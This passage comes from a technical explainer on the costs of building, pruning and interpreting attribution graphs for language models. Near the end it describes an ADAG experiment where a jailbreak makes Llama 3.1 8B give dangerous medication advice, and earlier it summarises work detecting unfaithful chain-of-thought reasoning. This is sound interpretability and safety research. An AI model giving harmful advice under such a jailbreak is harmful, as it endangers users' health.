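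The formula also leaves out the work of applying the frozen attention patterns, which involves no model weights. This work grows with the square of the prompt length in each pass. For a model with Gemma 2 2B's dimensions, it adds about 3% to the bound at 2,000 tokens but 150% at 100,000, unless the code skips later layers and positions. Some models require less of this work because certain layers attend only to nearby tokens.

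If code made all these savings and every layer attended to the whole prompt, a full graph would take as much compute as training the CLT when the prompt reached nearly 70,000 tokens, instead of 31,000. Many of the documents and agent transcripts that people give to current models are longer than that.

### How memory grows

The edges form a matrix with a row for each target and a column for each source. With L0·n features on both sides, it has about $(L0\,n)^2$ entries. The matrix and the compute both grow with the square of the prompt length, but halving L0 halves the compute and cuts the matrix to a quarter of its size.

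Memory limits prompt length well before compute does. At an L0 of 100, the matrix would fill an 80 GB H100 at about 1,400 tokens, while the backward passes for a prompt of that length would take less than half an hour. At 31,000 tokens, the matrix would take up 38 TB.

These sizes are approximate. Error nodes and token embeddings add 27 columns per token for a 26-layer model, which makes the matrix about a quarter larger. But most entries must be zero, because a feature can't affect earlier layers or earlier tokens. Storing only the possible edges would reduce the matrix to roughly a quarter of its size, and using two bytes per edge would halve that. With both changes, the matrix would still take about 50 TB at 100,000 tokens.

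### Expanding the most influential nodes first

Researchers prune most of the edges in a full graph before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore sometimes compute only the part that is likely to survive pruning, using an adaptive method that starts from the output and works backwards.

1. Run a backward pass from each output node. This gives the direct effect of every feature on the outputs.
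2. Estimate how much each feature influences the outputs, both directly and through the features already explored.
3. Run backward passes from the k most influential features that haven't been explored yet, and add their incoming edges to the graph.
4. Update the estimates and repeat until the graph has a chosen number of explored nodes.

Exploring at most K features reduces the compute from 2·P·L0·n² to about 2·P·K·n, which grows linearly with prompt length. At half an H100's peak speed, with the 2-billion-parameter model and a limit of 7,500 features, a 2,000-token prompt would take about two minutes instead of 53, and a 100,000-token prompt under two hours instead of 2,200.

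Memory depends on which edges the code keeps. The edges among 7,500 explored features take up 225 MB at any prompt length. But each backward pass finds edges from all the active features, and the code must keep at least a running total of their influence to choose which to explore next. Keeping every edge into the explored features would take 6 GB at 2,000 tokens and 300 GB at 100,000.

The method works only if the influence estimates are good. Ameisen and colleagues tested them on 20 prompts by switching off each feature and measuring how much the model's output changed. Their influence score predicted these changes best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output and then its activation. This supports expanding features in order of influence, although 20 prompts is a small sample.

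Limiting the number of nodes also loses information. While building the graph, Ameisen and colleagues treat unexplored features as errors, because they have not traced where the activation of those features comes from. At an L0 of 100, a limit of 7,500 nodes covers every active feature in a prompt of up to 75 tokens. The same limit covers under 4% of active features at 2,000 tokens and less than 0.1% at 100,000 tokens.

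How much this matters depends on how models use long contexts. A small part of the graph could explain most of a prediction that depends mainly on a few token positions, but a graph of the same size would miss much more if the computation were spread over thousands of tokens. Lindsey and colleagues listed this as an open question in August 2025.

The same problem arises in image generators because they process many positions at once. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced FLUX.1, an open text-to-image model. A 512-by-512 image has 1,024 positions, and the text input has another 512. They considered a backward pass for every feature infeasible, so they limited each graph to 1,000 passes. They also collected the edges from unexpanded features in separate "truncation-error" nodes, so readers can distinguish what the search left out from what the transcoder failed to reconstruct.

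Their graphs for image features had a median of about 10,000 nodes. Merging each feature's copies across positions into one node reduced this about tenfold. Merging makes graphs easier to read, but it doesn't reduce the number of backward passes because it happens after them. It can also hide cases where a feature has a positive effect at one position and a negative effect at another.

### Settings and hardware for circuit-tracer

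By default, circuit-tracer limits a graph to 7,500 feature nodes and runs backward passes in batches of 256, so a graph with the maximum number of features needs 30 batches. The passes in a batch start from different targets but reuse the activations from the same forward pass. Batching doesn't reduce the arithmetic, but it uses the GPU much more efficiently.

Larger batches use more memory. Each pass needs a gradient vector for every token, so at two bytes per number, a batch of 256 on Gemma 2 2B uses about 24 MB per layer for a 20-token prompt and 2.4 GB for a 2,000-token prompt. Users with long prompts or small GPUs can choose a smaller batch, which takes longer.

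*CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether code written by Gemma 2 2B is correct, is a practical example of these limits. It allows at most 8,192 feature nodes, uses batches of 64 and skips any prompt longer than 550 characters, which is only a few lines of code.

The CLT's weights can also exceed GPU memory. The larger public CLT for Gemma 2 2B has 2.5 million features and, by the parameter formula, about 84 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 167 GB, twice the memory of an H100. But computing the graph requires decoder vectors only for the prompt's active features. For a 20-token prompt with 2,000 active features, these vectors take up about 124 MB.

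circuit-tracer therefore keeps the decoders on disk and loads vectors only when it needs them. Hanna and colleagues report that the memory needed is then similar to that of the original model. The encoders are harder to avoid, since finding the active features means computing every feature's activation. They take up 11.5 GB for this CLT, but the library can also load them only when it uses them, and a single layer's encoder takes less than half a gigabyte.

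With these savings, Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. The smaller figure matches the memory of the free GPUs on Google Colab, a service for running Python code in a browser. More memory speeds up tracing, because the library can use larger batches and load less from disk.

Loading from disk isn't always enough to fit the computation in GPU memory. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses edits to a model's factual knowledge to find where an attribution graph represents a fact. It uses the smaller CLT for Gemma 2 2B, which has 426,000 features, and runs on a GPU with 48 GB of memory. Preparing the CLT also takes about 96 GB of system RAM. GPU memory is still the main constraint, so the code has to load the decoder in slices.

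### The largest models that the library supports

In the November 2025 paper, circuit-tracer worked with models of up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open-source tools. The largest model the library currently lists is Gemma 3 27B, which has per-layer transcoders from Google DeepMind. The largest listed model with a CLT is OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B.

Support for Gemma 3 came in January 2026 with a second way of running models, based on the NNsight library. It works with most open models, but the documentation still describes it as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient than the first. To read a graph, users also need files of example texts that show what each feature responds to. At the release, only the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 models and some of the 1-billion-parameter ones had these files.

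According to the paper, circuit-tracer is designed for a single GPU. At two bytes per parameter, Gemma 3 27B takes up 54 GB, which leaves only 26 GB of an 80 GB GPU for everything else. A model with 40 billion parameters would fill the GPU. The single-GPU limit comes from the software rather than the method. *ADAG* (2026), which traces neurons instead of transcoder features, already splits a 32-billion-parameter model over several GPUs.

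### Measured run times

A graph for a short prompt on a small model takes seconds. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports a wait of a few seconds for a Gemma 2 2B graph on Neuronpedia. The formula gives 0.3 seconds for a 20-token prompt at half an H100's peak speed. The reported wait also includes running the CLT, loading weights, pruning and sending the graph to the browser, so a gap of this size isn't surprising.

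*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reported times of up to a minute or two for models of up to 14 billion parameters, and these times also fit the formula reasonably well. A pass through a 14-billion-parameter model takes seven times as much arithmetic as one through a 2-billion-parameter model. With 7,500 passes and 50 tokens, the bound is $1.05\times10^{16}$ FLOPs, or about 20 seconds at half an H100's peak speed.

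Mazur and colleagues' image graphs take much longer to compute. Their 1,000 backward passes take about 40 minutes on one H100, or 2.4 seconds each. FLUX.1 has about 12 billion parameters, so a pass over 1,536 positions should take less than a tenth of a second. Most of the time must go to something other than multiplying by the model's weights. Computing contributions from active features at over a thousand positions may account for some of it, and small batches could also leave the GPU idle for much of the time.

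Computing graphs for many prompts can take a long time even when each graph is quick. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on only 260 prompts because generating them takes so much compute. Neuron-based tracing can handle larger samples. *ADAG* processed 10,000 prompts on Llama 3.1 8B in about six hours on four GPUs.

Checking a graph can take more compute than producing it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports that generating a graph, measuring its features on test prompts, grouping them and extracting a subgraph took 14 to 24 minutes on one L4, a fairly small Nvidia GPU. Its full set of experiments, which swap features between prompts, took about 20 hours on eight H100s. That is about 160 H100-hours, more than the 141 that Draye and colleagues used to train their CLT for Llama 3.2 1B.

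*Circuit-Diff* uses compute in a similar way, mainly for patching, which means replacing part of the model's internal state and measuring the effect. One experiment with 24 factual edits needed 154,345 measurements and took 10.3 GPU-hours. Each measurement took only a quarter of a second, but a typical edit needed about 6,300.

### Tracing a long reasoning text

Many models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. An attribution graph explains the model's prediction at only one position, so explaining a whole chain of thought takes many graphs.

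Attribution graphs for different predictions in the same prompt can share much of their computation. In an ordinary language model, later tokens don't affect the computation at earlier positions, so the edges between earlier features stay the same as the text gets longer. A full graph for the last token therefore contains every feature-to-feature edge for the earlier predictions, and each extra prediction needs only a few more passes from its output nodes. Adaptive graphs share less, because each prediction may depend on different features.

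In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) made one graph for each reasoning step instead. They trained per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B and used circuit-tracer to build the graphs. They then trained a classifier to recognise incorrect steps from graph properties such as the number of active features and how densely they connect.

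Zhao and colleagues measured performance by how often the classifier ranks a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one, where guessing would give 50%. On arithmetic problems, the classifier scored 92%, compared with 76% for the best alternative method. On school maths word problems, the scores were 70% and 63%. The graphs clearly contain useful information about errors, but the researchers say their approach takes too much compute to be a practical way to check a model's reasoning.

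The number of active features may be part of the problem. Circuit-tracer's instructions for these transcoders use 128 active features per layer as an example. Across Llama's 32 layers, that would be about 4,100 per token, or 41 times the L0 of 100 used in the calculations above. At that count, an uncapped edge matrix would fill an 80 GB GPU after about 35 tokens.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reduced the cost by tracing only selected tokens. Its method is meant to detect reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. For each sentence in the chain of thought, the method does the following.

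1. It discards tokens that the model was very sure about, since these are less likely to mark a decision.
2. It replaces each remaining token with an alternative and has the model write the rest of the sentence again. A token counts as important if this changes the sentence's meaning or the model's later predictions.
3. It keeps the tokens with the highest combined scores for uncertainty and importance.
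4. It traces backwards from the last of these tokens and includes only source features at the selected positions.

Selecting tokens only limits which features can appear in the graph. The model still processes the full text, so the remaining features keep the context they depend on.

They compared this with Zhao and colleagues' method on four datasets, using the same model and transcoders. The tests used one 80 GB A100, an Nvidia GPU from the generation before the H100. Full tracing ran out of memory on two of the datasets. Selecting tokens reduced the number of traced tokens by 62% to 69% and peak memory by 48% to 55%. On the two datasets where both methods ran, selecting tokens reduced run time by 68% and 47%.

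If the edge matrix were the only thing in memory, tracing a third of the tokens would reduce memory use by almost 90%. The actual reduction is smaller, which suggests that much of the memory holds data that doesn't shrink when fewer tokens are traced, such as the weights of the model and its transcoders. Selecting tokens also takes compute, because the model has to rewrite part of a sentence for every candidate.

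Detection also improved. The F1 score, which combines the share of unfaithful texts that a method catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, rose from 66.7 to 71.5 on one dataset and from 62.8 to 72.8 on the other. But Shen and colleagues also used a different detector, which compares the graphs with the model's internal representation of the written text, so the better scores don't show that the discarded tokens were unimportant. Features at those positions might still matter to someone who wants to understand the computation rather than classify it.

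### The added cost of explaining attention

All the costs so far are for graphs that treat attention patterns as fixed. Kamath and colleagues' method for explaining these patterns requires looking at pairs of features.

An attention head decides how much one position should draw on another by computing a score from both residual streams. The position that receives information is called the query, and the position that supplies it is the key. Before normalisation, the score for head h is

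$$\text{score}_h = x_q^{\top}\,W_{QK}^{h}\,x_k$$

where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at the query and key positions, and $W_{QK}^h$ is a fixed matrix. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write each residual stream as a sum of features. If a feature i at the query has activation $a_i$ and decoder vector $v_i$, and a feature j at the key has $a_j$ and $v_j$, their contribution to the score is

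$$a_i\,a_j\;v_i^{\top}\,W_{QK}^{h}\,v_j$$

With 100 active features at each position, one attention head's score for one pair of positions has 10,000 feature-pair terms, plus others for biases and reconstruction errors. In a model with 26 layers and eight heads per layer, a 20-token prompt would have about 440 million terms. A 2,000-token prompt would have 4.2 trillion, or 17 TB at four bytes each.

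Storing and reading the terms is harder than computing them. If each head uses 256-dimensional vectors, as in Gemma 2 2B, computing all 4.2 trillion terms takes about $2\times10^{15}$ FLOPs, less than 1% of the bound for an ordinary full graph at the same length. Researchers can therefore compute the terms for a particular head and pair of positions when they need them, and read only the largest.

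Researchers first need to know which attention heads to look at. An ordinary attribution graph doesn't show this, because the backward pass adds up all the routes between two features. Separating the routes gets exponentially harder as the number of layers between the features grows, and using a cross-layer transcoder doesn't make it easier.

Kamath and colleagues solved this by putting features in the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes through at most one attention layer, so its attention part is a sum with one term per head. Each term, called a head loading, measures how much that head contributed to the edge. In the Aunt Sally example, they selected roughly 3% to 10% of the heads for their high loadings.

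This makes the number of terms manageable, but it doesn't fully explain the attention pattern. A head divides its attention among positions, so a token may receive attention partly because the scores for other tokens are low. Checking every alternative in a 2,000-token prompt would take up to 20 million terms for one head at one query position. Kamath and colleagues can calculate these scores but have no way to find the important ones automatically, and they describe the overall approach as somewhat brute force.

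The method also requires training a set of autoencoders first, even for someone who already has a CLT. The set has as many parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, so for a 26-layer model it is about a seventh the size of a CLT. Kamath and colleagues also tried keeping the transcoders and adding features for the attention layers, but reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

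## Pruning the graph and reading it

Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges, which is too many to read. Researchers use a pruning algorithm to discard the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. They then label the remaining features, group them, and test the resulting explanation on the original model. For short prompts, pruning takes a fraction of a second, while the manual steps usually take a person hours.

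### The pruning algorithm

Ameisen and colleagues remove nodes first and then edges. They rank both by their influence on the output over all paths, including indirect ones.

1. Convert the edges into absolute, rescaled shares, as for the replacement score. The result is a matrix A, whose entry in row t and column s is the share of target t's input that comes from source s.
2. Add up the influence over paths of every length. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, so A² covers all paths of two edges, A³ all paths of three, and so on. The sum is

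$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

3. Give each output node a weight equal to the model's probability for that token. If w is the vector of these weights, $w^{\top}B$ gives every node's influence on the output.
4. Sort the nodes by influence and keep those at the top of the list that together hold 80% of the total.
5. Rescale the edges of this smaller graph and calculate the influence scores again. Each edge's score is its share of the target's input times the target's influence. For an output node, use its probability instead. Keep the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total.

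The published pseudocode multiplies B and w in the wrong order, which would give every node a score of zero because output nodes have no outgoing edges. A reimplementation needs the order above, which matches the paper's text.

Taking absolute values makes features that suppress the answer count as much as those that promote it. This keeps inhibition visible, but it also ranks two large effects highly even when they cancel each other out.

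### A worked example

Suppose a graph has five nodes: the token "Dallas", a "Texas" feature, a "place name" feature, a "say Austin" feature and the output "Austin". The numbers here are invented, and the output has a weight of 1.

| Edge | Effect | Share of target's input | Share after node pruning | Edge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas | 2.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Dallas → place name | 1.5 | 1.00 | – | – |
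| Texas → say Austin | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| place name → say Austin | −1.0 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Dallas → say Austin | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| say Austin → output | 4.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Texas → output | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

"Say Austin" supplies 0.8 of the output's input, so its influence is 0.8. "Texas" supplies 0.2 directly and 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.608 through "say Austin", for a total of 0.808. "Place name" acts only through "say Austin", so its influence is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Every path starts at "Dallas", so its influence is 1.

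The scores add up to 2.768, and "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" account for 94% of that total. With a threshold of 95%, the algorithm removes only "place name". Each node in such a small graph carries a large share of the total, so a threshold of 80% would also remove "say Austin".

The algorithm now has to rescale the edges into "say Austin", because one of them has been removed. The scores of the five remaining edges add up to 2.76. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" contributes only 1.4% of this total, so the algorithm drops it. The final graph has four nodes and four edges.

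### The computing cost of pruning

Inverting a matrix for n nodes takes about 2n³ FLOPs and gives every node's influence on every other node. Pruning needs only each node's influence on the outputs, which takes much less compute to calculate. The code can start with the vector of output weights, repeatedly multiply it by A to move the influence back one edge at a time, and add up the results.

In the example, the first step gives 0.8 to "say Austin" and 0.2 to "Texas". The second step splits the 0.8 among "Texas", "place name" and "Dallas", and passes the 0.2 to "Dallas". After the third step, all the influence has reached "Dallas" and none is left to pass on.

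Each step takes about 2n² FLOPs, and few steps are needed because edges only run from earlier layers to later ones. *One Nonlinearity Left*, a blog post that rebuilds the method on a toy model, confirmed this with 306 active features in eight layers, where the series ended after eight terms. With token embeddings and outputs included, a model with L layers needs at most L+1 steps.

The table compares the two methods for a 26-layer model with 100 active features per token, summed over layers. The last row is the upper bound for computing the graph in a model with 2 billion parameters.

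| FLOPs | 20 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverting the matrix | $1.6\times10^{10}$ | $1.6\times10^{16}$ | $2\times10^{21}$ |
| Passing a vector back | $2.2\times10^{8}$ | $2.2\times10^{12}$ | $5.4\times10^{15}$ |
| Backward passes for the full graph | $1.6\times10^{14}$ | $1.6\times10^{18}$ | $4\times10^{21}$ |

For short prompts, the choice hardly matters. At 2,000 tokens, inversion would take about eight minutes on an H100 in 32-bit arithmetic, if the GPU had enough memory. The inverse is as large as the original matrix, so storing it would take another 160 GB, while the vector would take less than 1 MB.

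Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode inverts the matrix, while the open-source library circuit-tracer passes a vector back through the graph. With the library's default cap of 7,500 features, either method would take a small fraction of a second.

### What pruning removes

With their default thresholds, Ameisen and colleagues typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500, although the exact numbers depend on prompt length. Most of the reduction in edges comes from removing nodes. A graph with a tenth of the nodes can have only a hundredth as many edges, so the edge step removes roughly four fifths of the remaining edges.

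Ameisen and colleagues chose the pruning thresholds by hand, to keep the important paths while making graphs small enough to interpret. Hanna and colleagues use the same values, 0.8 and 0.98, as defaults in circuit-tracer. Ameisen and colleagues also report how the node threshold affects the graph for one prompt, in which the 18-layer research model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group". The completeness score in that comparison treats removed nodes as errors.

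| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers the score by only 0.04. Pruning it from 55 to 27 lowers the score by 0.12, about ten times as much per node removed. A researcher who prunes the graph below its default size therefore loses a lot of the explanation and saves only a little reading time.

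Pruning can also remove a feature that reveals an unexpected concept, because influence scores rank active features by their effect on the output, and that feature's effect may be small. Features that are inactive because something suppressed them don't appear in the graph unless researchers add them by hand. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing pairs of prompts, for example one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Comparing pairs doubles the number of graphs to make and read.

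### Sparse training or heavier pruning

Researchers can get a small graph by training a transcoder with few active features or by pruning more heavily. To compare the two, Lindsey and colleagues trained transcoders with different levels of sparsity on GPT-2, pruned the resulting graphs to different degrees, and looked at which combination gave the best replacement score for a given final size.

Relying entirely on transcoder sparsity or entirely on pruning gave worse results than combining them. The transcoder should have an estimated 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph. For a graph with 50 features per token after pruning, the transcoder should have 250 to 500 active features per token. Ameisen and colleagues' tenfold reduction in nodes is at the upper end of this range.

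Following this advice increases the compute and memory each graph needs. A full graph for a transcoder trained to have 500 active features per token needs ten times as many backward passes as one for a transcoder with 50, and a hundred times as much memory for the edges. At 500 features per token, circuit-tracer's default cap would cover every feature only in prompts of up to 15 tokens.

The estimate comes from a small model and uses the replacement score, which doesn't measure how easy the features are to interpret. A transcoder with more active features might reconstruct the model better but have features that are harder to label. Someone who spends most of their time on labelling may therefore prefer a sparser transcoder than these results suggest.

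### Labelling and grouping the features

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers explore it in an interactive interface, where they can click on a node to see its strongest connections, the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes.

The easiest features to label are those that respond to a particular word, which are common in early layers, and those that promote a particular word, which are common in late layers. Features in the middle layers are usually more abstract, so researchers may need to look at the example texts, the promoted tokens and the neighbouring features together to label them.

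Labels are often wrong. Ameisen and colleagues made many mistakes even when they studied addition, where they could later check each feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. One feature detected the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but from example texts they had thought it detected sums ending in 5. Most features can't be tested this completely, so similar mistakes in other graphs would be harder to notice.

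Researchers then group features that play the same role. When the 18-layer model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to different forms and uses of the word "digital". Only the first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features affect the same later nodes, so they can form one group. On a prompt about digital technology, keeping them apart might make more sense.

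This dependence on context makes grouping hard to automate. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features by their decoder vectors and by their connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Labels also don't carry over easily from one prompt to another. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts.

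Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) reported that understanding the circuits took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts with only tens of words. A similar figure, from a Neuronpedia podcast, is about two hours per prompt for an experienced analyst.

At an assumed labour cost of 60 dollars an hour, two hours of analysis per prompt cost 120 dollars. The GPU time for a 20-token graph costs far less than a cent. Training the CLT for Llama 3.2 1B would cost about 415 dollars in rented GPU time, so labour would cost more than the training run after four prompts. For Gemma 2 9B, with an estimated training cost of 76,000 dollars, that would take about 630 prompts.

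These figures cover every graph, including those that explain nothing. Lindsey and colleagues estimated a success rate of about a quarter for Haiku. At that rate, each useful explanation takes about eight hours of work.

### Testing an explanation by intervention

The local replacement model may work differently from the original model, so researchers change some features in the original and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

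Cross-layer features complicate this test because they write to many layers. Adding a feature's decoder vector at each layer could count its effect twice, since a change at one layer may already cause part of the change at the next. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and calculate what the MLP outputs there would be if the feature had a different activation. They then hold the outputs at those values and let the model run normally after the range, except that attention patterns stay frozen throughout.

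If the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, changing A will nearly always change B as predicted, because the edge was calculated from the same vectors that the intervention uses. A more informative test is whether the change in B then affects feature C and the output.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Texas experiment on Gemma 2 2B. In layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set California features, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, to 10 times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

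This matches the result for Haiku, but the changes were much larger than switching features off. Ameisen and colleagues also often needed large negative values to change the output. In the acronym example, reversing the single feature in the "say _A" group had little effect, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. They usually tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. Such tests can confirm that a group pushes the output in the predicted direction, but they are much weaker evidence of how strongly it does so in normal use.

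In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature and compared the effects on later features with the influence predicted by the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the predicted and measured effects were in the same order.

*One Nonlinearity Left* suggests one reason for the remaining disagreement. In its toy model, suppressing one feature made about 20 of the 96 features in each later layer switch on or off. The graph can't predict this because it holds the set of active features fixed. Its predicted changes had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the real ones after one layer, but 0.48 after six. Freezing the normalisation caused about 5% of the error two layers later. The toy model has no attention, so the proportions could be quite different in a real language model.

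Each intervention needs only one partial run of the model. Testing ten groups over 26 layer ranges each, on a 20-token prompt, would take at most about $2\times10^{13}$ FLOPs in a model with 2 billion parameters, which is less than the upper bound for computing the graph. For a single explanation, deciding what to test and interpreting the results take much longer than running the tests.

### Labelling features with probe prompts

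*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* tries to replace most of the manual labelling with measurements. It works as follows.

1. A language model reads the original prompt and proposes relevant concepts, such as Dallas, Texas and "capital". A person approves the list.
2. The language model writes a short probe prompt for each concept, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas".
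3. The software measures how strongly each feature in the graph responds to every token of every probe.
4. Fixed rules turn these responses into labels. A feature that consistently peaks on "Texas" gets the label "Texas". One that peaks on a function word such as "is", just before "Austin", gets the label "say Austin".
5. Features with the same label form a group.

For the Dallas prompt, the method reduced a graph of 322 nodes to 39 features in 13 groups. It also improved on at least one standard automatic label. A feature that responded most strongly to Texas and related words had the label "AssemblyCulture" on Neuronpedia, and the new method labelled it "(Texas) related".

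On five prompts, the selected features had an average replacement score of 0.54, compared with 0.70 for the graphs they came from. Completeness fell from 0.90 to 0.83. These scores show that the method kept many of the important features, but they don't test the labels, since grouping the same features differently would barely change the scores.

The labels were more consistent than those from simple clustering by some measures, such as how often features in a group peak on the same token. But the method uses peak tokens to form the groups, which gives it an advantage on that measure.

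The pipeline takes 14 to 24 minutes per graph, compared with two hours of manual work. Its main limitation is that it can only find concepts that appear in the prompts or on the approved list. If a model reached its answer in an unexpected way, the pipeline would probably give the relevant features misleading labels, and finding unexpected mechanisms is one of the main reasons to make attribution graphs. The rules also need adjusting for new kinds of text. With English probes, the pipeline produced no usable groups for a French prompt. To get them, someone had to add French probes, extend the list of words to ignore and correct some of the results by hand.

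### Grouping and describing features with ADAG

*ADAG* automates the process from tracing to written descriptions without needing a list of concepts. It traces neurons, but its grouping and description steps would also work with transcoder features.

ADAG describes each neuron by two profiles. One records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other records how much the neuron contributed to each likely output. Two neurons belong together if both profiles are similar, so ADAG combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. For similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. ADAG averages the results over many prompts and divides the neurons into groups, but a person chooses the number of groups.

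With this approach, at most 0.1% of the neuron pairs within groups had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 14% for k-means, a standard clustering method.

A language model then writes several descriptions of each group. A second model is given only a description and predicts the group's profile from it. The system keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real values.

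The researchers compared these descriptions with a human expert's on eight hand-assembled groups from the Dallas circuit. For input profiles, the average correlation was 0.77 for the language model and 0.78 for the expert. For output profiles, it was 0.81 for the model and 0.65 for the expert. The comparison favours the language model because the researchers chose the best of its 20 attempts by the same score they reported. That score measures how well a description helps another model predict numbers, which isn't necessarily how well it helps a person understand the circuit.

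With 64 groups, two profiles each and 20 attempts per profile, ADAG would write 2,560 descriptions and score each one. The input descriptions come from open models with 8 billion parameters. If each call processed 5,000 tokens, writing and scoring the input descriptions would take about $2\times10^{17}$ FLOPs, or seven minutes on an H100 at half its peak speed. Generating text usually runs below that speed, and the output descriptions need paid calls to Claude Haiku 4.5. But one run covers a whole set of prompts, so the cost per prompt is small compared with the cost of hours of human work.

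A harder test used a jailbreak that makes Llama 3.1 8B give dangerous advice about medication. ADAG grouped the neurons involved in about 150 versions of the prompt. The researchers then switched each group off or doubled its activity and had a language model judge 50 responses each time. Without intervention, 28% of responses were harmful.

| ADAG's label for the group | Harmful responses, group off | Harmful responses, group doubled |
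|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Of the first two groups, one responds to the word "pills" and makes the model more cautious, while the other responds to "ridiculous" and makes the jailbreak more likely to work. The activity of both groups also tracked how often the jailbreak succeeded across the versions of the prompt.

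The other labels are less reliable. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice instead of making it more common, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled harmful advice instead of reducing it. The researchers think the "urgent medication reminders" group mainly helps the model follow instructions in general, which its label doesn't suggest.

An analyst who trusted the labels would therefore have misunderstood at least two of the five groups. The interventions revealed the problem, and ADAG's researchers had automated most of the work on those too, including judging the responses. They still had to choose the prompts and the number of groups, notice when a label and an intervention disagreed, and work out why. That should take much less time than labelling hundreds of features, but nobody has measured how many hours it saves.

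## Per-layer transcoders and raw neurons as cheaper alternatives

*ADAG* traces the model's own neurons, so it doesn't require training a transcoder. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) must be trained, but for a 26-layer model they have only about a seventh as many parameters as a CLT with the same number of features. A CLT is worth the extra compute only if its graphs accurately describe what the model does and either explain more of the model or take less time to read.

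### What the extra training buys

Training PLTs with as many features and tokens as the estimated CLT for Gemma 2 2B would take about $5.5\times10^{19}$ FLOPs. At half of an H100's peak speed, that is 31 H100-hours and about 90 dollars, compared with 210 H100-hours and 620 dollars for the CLT. PLTs also need much less memory at once, because each layer can train separately. The weights, gradients and optimiser state take about 4 GB for one PLT layer and 800 GB for the whole CLT.

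Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs and PLTs on 18L, their small research model. With the same total number of features, a replacement model built from a CLT matched 18L's most likely next token more often than one built from PLTs. CLTs also gave a better trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, and did better on two automated interpretability tests. In one test, Claude saw example texts for each of two features and had to identify which feature a new text activated.

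For the "telephone" prompt, a graph made with 10 million PLT features had a replacement score of 0.37, compared with 0.61 for the CLT graph. Their completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.78 for the PLTs and 0.80 for the CLT. For another prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 3.7 edges with the PLTs and 2.3 with the CLT.

Path length may explain most of the gap in replacement scores. If each edge avoids error nodes with a probability equal to the completeness score, a CLT path of 2.3 edges avoids them entirely with probability 0.80^2.3, or 0.60, and a PLT path of 3.7 edges does so with probability 0.78^3.7, or 0.40. These results are close to the measured scores, even though the path lengths come from a different prompt. The PLTs seem to have captured each step about as well as the CLT, but their paths had more steps, each of which could lead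 to an error node.

Each example covers a single prompt and compares CLTs and PLTs with the same number of features, not the same amount of compute. But averages over a larger set of prompts also show an advantage for CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the completeness and replacement scores more than any other change to the method. Adding features also helped a lot, but with diminishing returns.

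### Why fewer features can offset a higher cost per feature

Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about equally well on others. They attribute this to a CLT needing far fewer features to reach a given level of performance. They didn't use sparse kernels, which would have helped the CLTs more.

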